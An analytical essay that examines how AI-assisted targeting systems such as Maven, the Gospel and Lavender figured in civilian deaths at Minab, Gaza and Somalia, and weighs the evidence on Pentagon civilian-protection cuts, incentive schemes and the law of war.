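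The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, which the UN Human Rights Council created in 2022, published its conclusions on 17 September 2026. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab by launching an indiscriminate attack. It reached a similar conclusion about a strike on a sports centre in Lamerd the same day as the Minab attack, but Central Command denied carrying out the Lamerd strike.

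For its whole report, the mission interviewed 73 people and examined satellite imagery, photographs and videos. It cannot bring charges, and it used a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires. It noted that it had received neither American answers to its questions nor full disclosure of the Pentagon's inquiry. Shalev reports that the mission had written to Washington three times.

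The mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. It cited murals, school signs and playgrounds, and reports of satellite images that appeared to show children gathered in the courtyard. It found that the failure "went beyond mere negligence" and that the United States had acted recklessly, knowing of a substantial risk that it would hit a civilian object.

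The Pentagon declined to comment on an outside organisation's report and repeated that its own investigation was continuing. Anna Kelly, a White House spokeswoman, replied that the Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. A senior administration official told Bloomberg that the United States "does not target civilians". None of them explained what anyone had done to verify the target. The official's denial also does not answer the mission's charge of recklessness, because a force can be reckless without intending to hit a school.

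One detail of the finding is uncertain. An early Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, attributed to the mission a statement that the United States had relied on intelligence about a senior Iranian commander at the site. The Times of Israel's longer account does not include this statement, and officials cited by Bloomberg described an old facility on a target list. If the statement is accurate, someone may have been studying the site shortly before the attack, which would make the failure to notice a school harder to excuse.

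The case that the United States breached its duty of precautions seems strong even without that detail. The site was a fixed target that the Americans had known about for years, the signs of a school were visible from above, and checking would have taken minutes. A defender could still argue that the mistake was reasonable. Just Security published a reply to a letter that had called the strike a likely violation. The reply argued that a mistake is unlawful only if it was unreasonable in the circumstances, and that nobody could decide this without a fuller inquiry. That was a fair reason for caution early on, but the American government has since had months to provide the missing facts.

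The finding of a war crime is harder to defend. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) challenges the mission's reasoning, although it says that the United States, Israel and Iran have undoubtedly all committed war crimes during the conflict. One difficulty is that an "indiscriminate" attack is usually one that is not directed at a specific military objective, whereas at Minab the Americans apparently aimed at a particular building they believed was military. The mission treated their failure to confirm this belief as enough to make the attack indiscriminate, but a court might not agree.

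It is also unclear whether the people who planned the strike knew of the risk. The analyst knew in 2019 that the site had changed, but there is no sign that the analyst helped to plan the strike. The planners may never have seen the note, which would make it hard to prove that any of them had a guilty mind. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of recklessness.

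Over-reliance on Maven could protect the staff who reviewed the list, because recklessness is harder to prove if they sincerely believed the software would flag old intelligence. But it could count against their superiors if the superiors knew that Maven had no such function, or had removed other people who might have caught the mistake. Lawfare urged investigators to consider whether Hegseth's dismantling of civilian protections had helped enable the attack.

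### Which change would have prevented the strike

The officials told Bloomberg that the strike resulted from an accumulation of smaller decisions. Some of the proposed improvements could easily have failed to save the children on their own.

Another week before the attack might not have helped. The military had already had about nine years after the walls went up to correct its file, and planners who trusted the file had no particular reason to examine Minab ahead of hundreds of other sites. Striking fewer targets on the first day might not have helped either, unless commanders had removed those with the oldest intelligence.

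Linking the analyst's system to the main database would have been more promising. Military experts told Albergotti that a target identified as a school would have come off the list. But if the note mentioned only new construction, someone would still have had to read it and follow up. The link also would not have helped with sites where no analyst had written a note.

A review by a civilian harm mitigation team would probably have given the school a good chance of being spared, because the team's job is to map nearby civilians. Bloomberg's sources were unsure whether a review would have been enough to prevent the strike. The team had one person left at Central Command, so much would have depended on whether that person reviewed the Minab target before the list became final.

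An alert in Maven might have worked too, but only if it was selective. Suppose the software marked every entry that nobody had reviewed for two years, and that this included 400 of the 1,000 targets. Staff without time to recheck 400 sites would soon learn to click past the alert. Commanders would have to refuse to strike a marked target until someone had cleared it, and that rule would then do more than the alert to prevent a mistaken strike.

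A rule of that kind for every planned target, with or without an alert, is the change most likely to have prevented the strike. Before a building could go on the final list, someone would have to examine a recent image of it and record its current use. This check would not depend on an old note reaching the right database or on anyone's beliefs about Maven. At ten minutes a target, 21 analysts could check 1,000 buildings in one eight-hour shift. If some images were unclear, the commander could leave those buildings until later in the war.

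The rule could still fail, because an analyst who has read "Revolutionary Guard facility" might mistake a playground for a parade ground, much as the Kabul team mistook containers of water for explosives. She would be less likely to make this mistake if she had to describe the image before she saw the file. It is hard to believe that she would have looked at painted walls, a football pitch and a separate entrance and written "naval base" without at least asking someone else to look.

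A rule would probably have saved the school, but that does not settle how much Maven contributed to the failure. Central Command's staff may never have routinely examined a fresh image of every target, in which case the school might have been just as vulnerable in a war planned on paper. Or they may have done so in earlier campaigns and stopped once Maven seemed to do it for them. Records of how often staff opened current imagery before and after the command adopted Maven would help distinguish these possibilities. Investigators would need to compare targets of similar age and importance, because staff approving hundreds of targets a day may open fewer images whatever software they use.

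## Testimony from Israeli intelligence officers about Gaza

Much of what outsiders know about the planning for Minab comes from officials involved in the later inquiry, while for Gaza there are accounts by officers who say they approved targets themselves. These accounts describe the war that began after Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel and abducted 240 on 7 October 2023. *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023) draws on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, and *‘Lavender’* (2024) draws on six intelligence officers. +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site that openly opposes Israel's occupation, published both investigations with its sister site, Local Call.

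### Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy?

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other structures as targets. In December 2024, The Washington Post described it as an umbrella system that draws on hundreds of algorithms. One of them searched thousands of satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to conceal digging for buried rockets. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer then adds it to the target bank, a list of places and people the military is ready to attack. In 2023, Aviv Kochavi, the army's recently retired chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day during the 11-day war of 2021.

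Lavender is a program that identifies people as potential targets. Officers say it gives almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes it relies on "positive unlabeled learning", a method that an officer from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described in a 2023 lecture. Engineers give the program data on people the army already suspects, and it searches the general population for others who resemble them. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones or addresses can raise a person's score. Officers choose the score above which someone becomes a potential target.

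This method needs no examples of confirmed civilians, so it is hard to tell from the training data how often the program mistakes a civilian for a fighter. To find out, someone has to investigate a sample of the people it nominates.

The Where's Daddy? system tracks the phones of people already marked as targets and alerts an officer when one of them seems to have entered a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function, but could not confirm other technical details. Phone tracking is imprecise, and people in Gaza often changed or lost their phones, so an alert may show only that a phone linked to the target is near his house.

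### What the officers say they did

Before the war, according to +972 Magazine, the army would bomb a militant in his family home only if he was a senior commander. Staff first had to confirm his role, find his address and establish when he was there. After 7 October the army allowed such strikes on every member of Hamas's military wing. The list of targets grew from a few dozen names to tens of thousands, including junior members whom Israel had not routinely tracked. Lavender supplied the names, about 37,000 at its peak.

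About two weeks into the war, the sources say, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's nominations and judged 90 per cent of them correct. The army then let officers adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence or asking why Lavender had chosen someone. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said he spent 20 seconds on each of dozens of names a day, only to make sure the target was a man. The army assumed that the armed groups had no women in their military wings, so officers took a female voice as a sign that Lavender had made a mistake. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or another man, all of whom would have passed this check.

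Officers also describe constant pressure for more names. One who worked in the army's targets division said staff felt "judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". B. recalled superiors shouting for more. On days when too few people scored high enough, he said, the army attacked people with lower scores. Another officer said he once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

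The army reported attacking 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day. In the 2014 war it attacked at most 6,231 in 51 days, about 122 a day, and intelligence sources say the air force still ran out of targets with military value after three weeks. In 2023 the software kept adding new targets. By mid-December the army had attacked more than 22,000, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

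### Who counted as a fighter

The principle of distinction permits attacks on members of an organised armed group, so the legality of a strike on someone Lavender had nominated depended first on whether he was a member. The sample check at least measured the relevant error, the share of nominations that were wrong. An error rate of one in ten among 37,000 people would mean that 3,700 were wrongly marked.

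The real number could be higher, depending on what the checkers counted as correct. The sources describe 90 per cent accuracy in identifying a person's "affiliation with Hamas", an organisation that also ran Gaza's government. If the checkers accepted a municipal clerk or an ordinary policeman as affiliated, more than one nomination in ten may have been a civilian under IHL. A source who worked with Lavender's data science team said the training data had included civil defence workers as Hamas operatives, so the program could have learned to nominate people who communicated as rescue workers do. Chance variation in the sample is a smaller concern, because finding 10 per cent wrong among 300 names would suggest a true rate of roughly 7 to 13 per cent.

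Lowering the threshold would also have made the sample out of date. Suppose 10,000 people score above 90, of whom 1,000 are civilians, and another 10,000 score between 80 and 90, of whom 3,000 are civilians. Lowering the threshold from 90 to 80 would double the list but quadruple the number of civilians on it, to 4,000. B. said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, Lavender began flagging civil defence staff and police officers. The magazine does not mention a new accuracy test after such a change.

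Some of the buildings raise a different problem of distinction. The army classed 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days as "power targets", which include tower blocks and public buildings. Officers who had worked on such targets in earlier wars said the army could always find a floor with some link to Hamas, but that the main purpose was to shock civilians into pressuring the group. Shocking civilians is not a military advantage that can make a building a lawful target. If these officers are right, a strike might have been unlawful even if an analyst had confirmed everything in the file.

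### How many deaths the army accepted

One officer said the army allowed up to 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant during the first weeks, and another said 15. B. said officers barely considered civilian casualties in the first week, and that the limit then fell to five before rising again. The army several times accepted more than 100 civilian deaths for a battalion or brigade commander. A source put the number accepted for Ayman Nofal, who led Hamas's Central Gaza Brigade, at about 300.

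The Washington Post also found evidence of looser limits on civilian deaths. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, told the newspaper that the acceptable ratio in 2014 was one civilian death for a high-level target. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimony, put the new figure at about 15 for a low-level Hamas member. A New York Times investigation published the same week put it at 20.

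A limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths is not unlawful in itself, but it cannot replace a judgement about what each strike would achieve. The officers say the army applied the same limit to every junior militant, regardless of his importance. One called these men "garbage targets", which suggests he saw little military advantage in killing them.

The estimates were also unreliable. According to +972 Magazine, software took the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly left. If ten houses had ten residents each and half the neighbourhood had left, the software would count five people in each house. But the 50 who stayed might be sheltering in two of the houses, 25 in each. Under a limit of five, an officer could approve strikes on all ten. One source said his unit had bombed a house without knowing that several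 families were hiding there.

A soldier described an even cruder method to The Washington Post. To estimate civilian casualties for a campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza, his unit counted the phones connected to a nearby tower and divided the total by the number of people thought to live in the district. Software showed a green light for a building if its estimated occupancy was 25 per cent or less. A block with 40 residents could therefore get a green light with ten people expected inside. The count left out children without phones and anyone whose battery was dead, in a territory where Israel had cut the electricity supply. The soldier said that phoning residents would have been more accurate but much slower.

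### Bombing people at home

The duty of precautions covers the time, place and weapon of an attack as well as the target's identity. Officers said the army usually bombed junior militants at home, often at night, because its systems could find them most easily there. They also said that no military activity was taking place in most of these homes.

The alert could be hours old by the time a bomb fell. One officer recalled a target who was at home at 8 p.m. The air force bombed the building at 3 a.m. By then he had moved elsewhere with his family, but two other families with children were still inside. Checking his location again before the attack might have prevented those deaths, even if Lavender had identified the man correctly.

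Three officers said the army used only unguided bombs against junior men whom Lavender had marked, to save more expensive weapons. It left these men alone if they lived in tower blocks, because it did not want to use a bomb precise enough to destroy a single floor. If a man lived in a smaller building, the army could bring it down on everyone inside. A shortage of guided bombs is a military consideration that can limit what is feasible. But if a man is too unimportant to justify an expensive bomb, killing him also brings less military advantage to weigh against the civilian deaths.

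Most of this testimony concerns bombs dropped by the air force, with drones mainly supplying information, although a drone did carry out the strike on the World Central Kitchen cars. The Post reports that image recognition software analysed drone footage, alongside phone signals, to estimate how many civilians were in an area. In earlier wars, officers had also used drone footage to confirm that people were leaving a high-rise before the air force destroyed it. +972 Magazine located at least two residential high-rises that Israel bombed without warning in the first weeks of this war. Arab News' *How Israel’s use of AI in Gaza has transformed warfare* (2025) mentions quadcopter drones fitted with machine guns.

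### The Israeli military's reply

The Israeli military (IDF, 2024) rejects these accounts in a statement last updated in October 2026. It describes Lavender as a database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence, and the Gospel as a tool that suggests which objects an analyst should research. Under its procedures, the analyst must examine each suggestion independently, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after an individual assessment of the military advantage and the expected civilian harm. The IDF says its procedures forbid approving strikes by category.

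In its April 2024 reply to the Guardian, the IDF also said that the clear majority of its munitions were precision-guided and that aircraft computers helped pilots drop the others accurately. CNN had reported a US intelligence estimate that about 45 per cent of the air force's munitions in Gaza were unguided. Neither the IDF's statement nor the US estimate shows which munitions the army used against junior militants.

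The officers were describing practice, so the IDF's description of its procedures contradicts them less directly than it may seem to. The IDF says that Lavender is not a list of people it may attack, but the officers complain that their superiors told them to treat it as one. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) also observes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

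The IDF told the Guardian that it has no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". This is hard to believe, because in a 2023 lecture the head of data science at Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" and said his team ranked the results and set a threshold. That tool may not have been Lavender itself, but three people familiar with Lavender described similar scoring to The Washington Post.

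The IDF's strongest point is that intelligence staff who identify targets do not approve the strikes, so an officer who spent 20 seconds on a name may not have known what lawyers and commanders did with it afterwards. B. himself said that collateral damage still had to be examined before a bombing was permitted. But if the later reviewers examined only how many people might die with a man, they would have had little chance of noticing that he was a civilian.

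### The dispute over twenty seconds

Kahn and colleagues say in a footnote, citing the Washington Post investigation, that the claim that operators had only seconds to decide was probably wrong. They put more weight on the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had accepted.

The Post gives them some support. It reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the army's "target factory" around the clock in the early days of the war, and that vetting a recommendation took from three minutes to five hours, so twenty-second checks were probably not the rule everywhere. But the article does not show that B.'s claim was wrong. It also reports that soldiers in the army's Gaza Division sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions. Another source told the Post that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male, which is close to B.'s account.

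Kahn and colleagues' claim about the accepted level of confidence has stronger support. Two people told the Post that the army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a Lavender prediction, but reduced this to one at the start of the war. This change would have lowered the standard even for an analyst who took five hours to validate one.

B.'s figures also suggest that lack of time was not the whole explanation. If "dozens" meant 60 names a day, his checks took 20 minutes in total. In a 12-hour shift, he could have spent 12 minutes on each name unless he had a lot of other work. He described the short check as a protocol adopted because it saved time and Lavender was usually right.

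### How far to trust the testimony

All the officers are anonymous, understandably, since Israel makes it a crime to describe military technology without approval. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the same people spoke to several outlets. +972 shared its sources' accounts with the Guardian, as Fortune (2024) noted, so the Guardian's report on Lavender is not independent confirmation. The Post interviewed more than a dozen people and obtained documents, so its reporting provides stronger support.

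| Claim | Who reports it | Other support | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender scores people as suspected militants | +972 Magazine, the Post | The Unit 8200 lecture | Its full list of data and past thresholds |
| About one nomination in ten was wrong | +972 Magazine | No published test | What the checkers counted as correct |
| The only check was sometimes that the target was male | +972 Magazine, the Post | No published order | How often, and for how long |
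| The army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant | +972 Magazine | Breaking the Silence, the New York Times | How many strikes used the full allowance |
| Software estimated civilian numbers crudely | +972 Magazine, the Post | Data the army left online | How far the estimates were wrong |

The data in the last row came from the source code of the army's evacuation website, where Human Rights Watch found it in May 2024. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks and included a running count of attacks in each, along with population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not establish for certain how the army had used the data.

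The officers disagree about how long these practices lasted. E. said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two. Others said the army didn't approve automatic use of Lavender's lists until about two weeks into the war, and that tens of thousands of names entered the tracking systems a few weeks later. If E. is right, the army may have used the lists this way only briefly. The two +972 investigations also conflict somewhat. In 2023 a source claimed that the army knew "exactly how much collateral damage there is in every home", while sources in 2024 described estimates with little connection to reality. Both accounts could describe files with a precise but unreliable number.

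Officers who took part in deadly strikes may want to blame their superiors or a machine, but some of their testimony incriminates them. One man said he added 1,200 names without an order. B. criticised the policy on civilian deaths but defended the statistical approach, so he wasn't simply denouncing the system he had worked in.

The most important missing evidence is any published record connecting a Lavender score to a particular strike. The army may not have complete records either. Officers said it stopped checking who had died after strikes on junior militants, and that they often did not know whether the target himself was dead. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully test the claims without access to the systems, but that the evidence points to a greater concern with speed than accuracy.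 Later overviews have not supplied the missing records, and IEMed (2025) still relies on the investigations of 2023 and 2024 for its account of what the Gospel and Lavender do.

### Over-trust or an order to trust

By the officers' account, most of the failure came from superiors telling reviewers to treat Lavender's nominations more or less as orders, rather than from automation bias. B. said he added nothing except a stamp of approval. The reviewers already knew that Lavender made mistakes, so training them to doubt it would have changed little. A rule requiring independent evidence for each name could have changed a great deal.

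Automation bias may still have influenced the people who made the policy. B. said that officers checked more carefully at first and relaxed once Lavender seemed to be getting it right. Parasuraman and Manzey describe a similar process in individuals, but here the lighter check became the protocol. The commanders were overconfident in the software if they thought a 90 per cent score on one sample would hold at every threshold. Alternatively, they may have expected many civilians to be on the list and chosen to risk their lives. One officer defended that choice, saying that in war there was no time to investigate every junior militant.

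Unit 8200's reorganisation may have made such choices harder to question. According to the Post, its commander, Yossi Sariel, promoted AI, cut Arabic specialists and removed several leaders considered resistant to the technology. By October 2023, 60 per cent of staff worked in engineering and technical roles, twice the share of a decade earlier. An internal audit had found that some of the language software misunderstood Arabic slang. Reports to senior commanders did not distinguish an algorithm's findings from those of human sources. If a commander did not know that a nomination came from software, automation bias could not have led him to approve it, but he also had no reason to ask about the software's error rate.

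Individual automation bias is a more plausible explanation for the attacks that soldiers in the Gaza Division carried out without any corroboration, since the rules seem to have required at least one supporting source. The Post's source said these soldiers were poorly trained in using the technology. They may have trusted Lavender too readily, but they may also have misunderstood the requirement or skipped the check because their superiors wanted more strikes.

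Even if the reviewers were only obeying orders, the army could not have carried out the policy on the same scale without the software. Sariel had written in 2021 that people were a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. If the army had had to investigate each junior militant by hand, it would have bombed fewer homes, if only because it did not know who most of these men were.

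## Orders, staffing and casualty records

Outsiders know about the pressure on Israeli officers to find targets mainly from accounts by some of those officers. The United States and Ukraine have recorded more of their priorities in action plans, staffing figures, strategies and reward schemes. Such documents can show that an institution wanted faster strikes or fewer checks. They rarely show that this caused a particular unlawful strike, because that depends on what the same people would have done under different orders.

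### A plan against misidentification

The Pentagon's fullest written commitment to protecting civilians is the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan of August 2022. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered it after the Kabul strike and the *New York Times* investigation of American air strikes. GAO found in 2024 that the plan included 61 of 68 recommendations from nine earlier studies, so most of its ideas had already been proposed.

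According to ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, the Pentagon assigned around 200 people to the work. About 30 of them joined a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence near Washington, and others joined regional commands and special operations headquarters. They were supposed to map civilians before an attack, keep the no-strike list up to date and, after a mistake, help find out what had gone wrong and put the lessons into training.

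The plan's objective on reducing misidentification also included measures against cognitive bias. Commands were to address biases such as confirmation bias, partly by using red teams, whose job is to argue against the prevailing view of a target. In Kabul, a red team might have asked what else the containers in Ahmadi's car could hold. A red team could also challenge a software label effectively, provided it can consult a source that the software did not use.

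The plan had little time to show results before the cuts began. The Center opened in 2023 and had trained 212 people in the basics by then, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*. It expected to reach full capability only at the end of 2025. Nobody appears to have published how many wrong targets its methods caught, so the support for them comes from earlier inquiries and the judgement of people who used them.

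One of those people was Wes Bryant, a former Air Force targeting specialist who became the Center's chief of civilian harm assessments. He told ProPublica that Admiral Frank Bradley, then head of the Joint Special Operations Command, ordered thorough reviews of mistaken strikes and changed procedures because of them. Bradley later defended a second strike on an alleged drug boat in the Caribbean, which killed survivors of the first strike. This suggests that a commander who takes civilian harm seriously under one policy may still defend a very questionable strike under another, although AI and misidentification were not the central issues in that case.

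Critics of the programme argued that the law of war and existing targeting procedures already protected civilians, and that more oversight could make commanders hesitate. They were right that the duty to verify a target did not depend on the plan, but commands also needed people to do the verifying. The inquiries that led to the plan had found commands that accepted the law and still failed to identify civilians.

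### What the Pentagon cut

Former personnel told ProPublica in March 2026 that around 90 per cent of the programme was gone, which would leave about 20 of the original 200 people. Most commands had no more than one adviser. Central Command had cut its team to one person but later refilled "a handful" of the posts for the Iran campaign.

The 90 per cent figure is an estimate by people who had lost their jobs or opposed the cuts. The Center's annual report, which The Intercept obtained, gives a firmer number for one part of the programme. Its staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, a cut of 78 per cent. The Pentagon also stopped work on a database for tracking civilian harm.

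The Pentagon inspector general's *Evaluation of the DoW's Implementation of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response*, issued on 13 May 2026, found progress until 2025, when two senior officials proposed major changes, Stars and Stripes (2026) reported. (DoW stands for Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth never announced a decision on the proposals, but funding for parts of the programme ended. Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* adds that the Pentagon sent Congress a repeal proposal in May 2025. Congress had required the Center by law, and ProPublica reports that officials cannot formally close it without congressional approval.

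Bryant called the evaluation a "whitewash" that played down the damage, according to The Intercept (2026). Just Security concluded from it that the Pentagon was breaking its own policy and federal law, but noted doubts about the political independence of the inspector general's office. If that office was inclined to protect the administration, its finding that officials had effectively shut down parts of the plan is more credible.

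The Pentagon has said little in its defence. It did not respond to ProPublica's questions in March. When ten Democratic lawmakers later accused Hegseth of gutting the programme, a spokesperson told ProPublica only that the department would reply to them directly. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, told senators in 2025 that he was committed to making the programme's ideas "part of our culture". Even if he meant it, he could still lack the staff to check a long target list.

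The cuts are well documented, but their effect on civilian deaths is not. In March, current and former officials told ProPublica that the full programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the previous year. Months later, current and former staff told ProPublica that nobody could know whether a stronger team would have prevented deaths in Yemen and Iran. The first statement is plausible across hundreds of strikes, since even a modest team would probably catch some errors, but it is still a prediction, and the second is safer for any single strike. An investigator also has to ask whether planners would have consulted the team and acted on its advice, as the absent review at Minab shows.

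Software has replaced some of the lost work. The Center built a prototype AI assistant that helps staff analyse data on the civilians in an area, and in an Army exercise it reportedly cut assessment time by 97 per cent. At that rate, a ten-hour assessment would take 18 minutes. This could help a command with only one adviser, and a defence official told The Intercept that related work in Maven gave civilians a better layer of protection. But the published result concerns speed. If the assistant leaves out a clinic, a lone adviser with 18 minutes for each assessment is unlikely to notice, and the commander may assume from the finished document that someone checked.

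### A strategy that ranks the risks

On 9 January 2026, seven weeks before the attack on Minab, Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the whole department. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Among AI researchers, alignment usually means how closely a system's behaviour matches what people want from it. Under the strategy, officials should remove obstacles in testing, certification and other processes, and a new board can waive requirements not fixed by statute. One of the strategy's priority projects would use AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes.

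The argument for this ranking is serious, but it works best for software whose errors are easy to discover and correct. If China fields better software first, American forces could lose a war that slower testing did nothing to prevent, and more people could die. Delay can also keep a useful safeguard out of service, such as a program that warns a crew about civilians. But while an office can fix a faulty logistics program after a bad week, a force may never learn that its targeting program was wrong about a person.

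The strategy is also relevant to the duty of precautions, because a force that shortens testing is less likely to know how often its nominations are wrong. The waiver power does not cover IHL, so an officer could not cite the strategy as permission to skip a feasible check. But she might reasonably conclude from it that her superiors would forgive a mistake more readily than a delay.

Nobody has shown that the strategy caused an unlawful strike. Central Command had used Maven for years before Hegseth signed the strategy, and the incorrect entry for the school in Minab was even older. To connect the strategy to an unlawful strike, an investigator would need to find that officials waived a test or overrode a warning under the new rules.

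### Twenty people against two thousand

The best-known figure for how many staff Maven can save comes from the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that the corps's targeting team of 20 people, using Maven, had outperformed the cell of 2,000 behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Airwars, a British organisation that monitors civilian harm, repeats the claim in *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Emelia Probasco of CSET, in a 2024 study of the corps, claimed only that the two were comparable.

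If "performance" means the number of targets processed, a small team with good software could well match a large one that moved files by hand. Comparing the share of targets each team identified correctly would require their error counts, which Whitworth's claim does not include. The 20 people may also depend on analysts elsewhere whose work reaches them through Maven, in which case some of the 2,000 jobs have moved rather than disappeared.

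Whitworth also said that Maven could support 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Each member of a cell of 2,000 working at the same total rate would have two hours. The large cell probably wasted much of its time, but its members had time to telephone a colleague or look up an old report.

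The corps's claim that 20 people using Maven can match the output of 2,000 is attractive to a budget office. It documents a reason to employ fewer people, but it is not evidence that fewer people made more mistakes. A commander could instead use Maven to give 200 people more time for each target. If the staff is cut, whether civilians are worse off depends on what the remaining 20 people no longer check.

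### Points for confirmed hits

Ukraine openly rewards its drone crews through a government scheme called the Army of Drones Bonus. Units upload video of their strikes, officials verify the hits, and the units receive points to spend on drones and other equipment in an online market. Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister who promoted the scheme, described the point values to journalists in 2025. By late that year, killing a Russian soldier earned 12 points, twice the earlier rate, and using a drone to help take a prisoner earned 120.

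The scheme makes military sense because crews that hit more targets get more drones, and the government can raise the points for whatever it most needs destroyed. But it also gives crews a material reason to see a hit where there was none, or to fire when they should wait. For example, a crew may have wounded a soldier who is now lying still. If he is too badly hurt to fight, attacking him again is unlawful, but a confirmed kill may earn the crew more drones than a wounded man. A crew short of drones might too readily believe that he is still reaching for his rifle.

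The tariff can also reward restraint. A prisoner is worth ten times as many points as a kill, so a crew has good reason to accept a surrender when it can. The video requirement is a partial safeguard, since a verifier may refuse points for a doubtful target. But crews choose what to submit, so a unit that hit a farmer's van by mistake could keep the footage to itself.

None of this proves that the points have caused an unlawful strike, and no published inquiry appears to have found that they did. Many of the strikes hit uniformed soldiers near a front line, where the incentive to strike quickly mostly encourages lawful attacks. The same points would be more dangerous in a campaign like the one in Gaza, where a confirmed hit might depend on a label that nobody had checked. Researchers could look for an effect by comparing rejected claims and reported civilian casualties before and after the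 government changed how many points a kill earned.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Casualty records allow a rougher test of whether AI or policy affects the number of civilian deaths. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 18 November 2026), written for Airwars and The Intercept, compares American strikes in Somalia in the two years before December 2017, when Maven's computer vision software reached an airbase there, with those in the two years after. The December 2017 date comes from *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the study, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the deaths per 100 strikes are calculated from them.

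| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. Only the other 19, which come from a higher death rate per strike, would suggest worse targeting.

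That second part is uncertain because it rests on few cases, about nine of 64 strikes (one in seven) and about 31 of 153 (one in five). Chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size, and a single strike on a crowded house could change the death rate noticeably.

Who recorded the strikes also changed during the later period. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, according to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*. More attentive monitors would find more deaths even if the strikes were no worse. The study's two minimum figures add up to 104 deaths in four years, but the Airwars page lists a minimum of 91 for the whole period since 2007, counting only confirmed deaths and those with fairly good evidence. Unless Airwars has since revised its totals, the study must include some reports that Airwars grades as weak or contested.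 The US military confirms only five civilian deaths in the whole period, which looks implausibly low and is too few to use for a comparison.

A larger problem is that American policy changed shortly before the software arrived. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities". The Intercept (2020) described this as removing Obama-era rules requiring near certainty before a strike. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have led to more strikes, more mistakes or both.

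Maven can't explain the first sharp increase in strikes, which Amnesty International (2019) dated to April 2017, eight months before Maven arrived. The US military's Africa Command counted 35 strikes in 2017 and 47 in 2018, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019). If 30 of the 35 took place from April onwards, the command was already carrying out strikes at a rate of 40 a year before it had the software.

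Improved software for reading video might have contributed to the next increase in strikes, when Africa Command carried out 28 in the first months of 2019 alone. The command attributed the increase to Somali forces fighting more often and collecting more information from their raids. Both explanations could be true, since new intelligence and faster video analysis each produce more targets.

The loosened rules also applied unevenly. The task force that killed Luul Dahir Mohamed and her daughter in April 2018 was still working under the "near certainty" rule, so a simple before-and-after comparison misdescribes the policy as well as the software.

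December 2017 is also a poor date for the software, because a program can be delivered without being used. According to Lawfare's review of Manson's book, some special operators found early Maven useless and disconnected it. They later found it sometimes helpful, although more than half of its detections were wrong. Manson reports that the first models were less than 30 per cent accurate in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10 per cent. Software this inaccurate could endanger civilians if crews believed it, but crews who had disconnected it could not have been suffering from automation bias.

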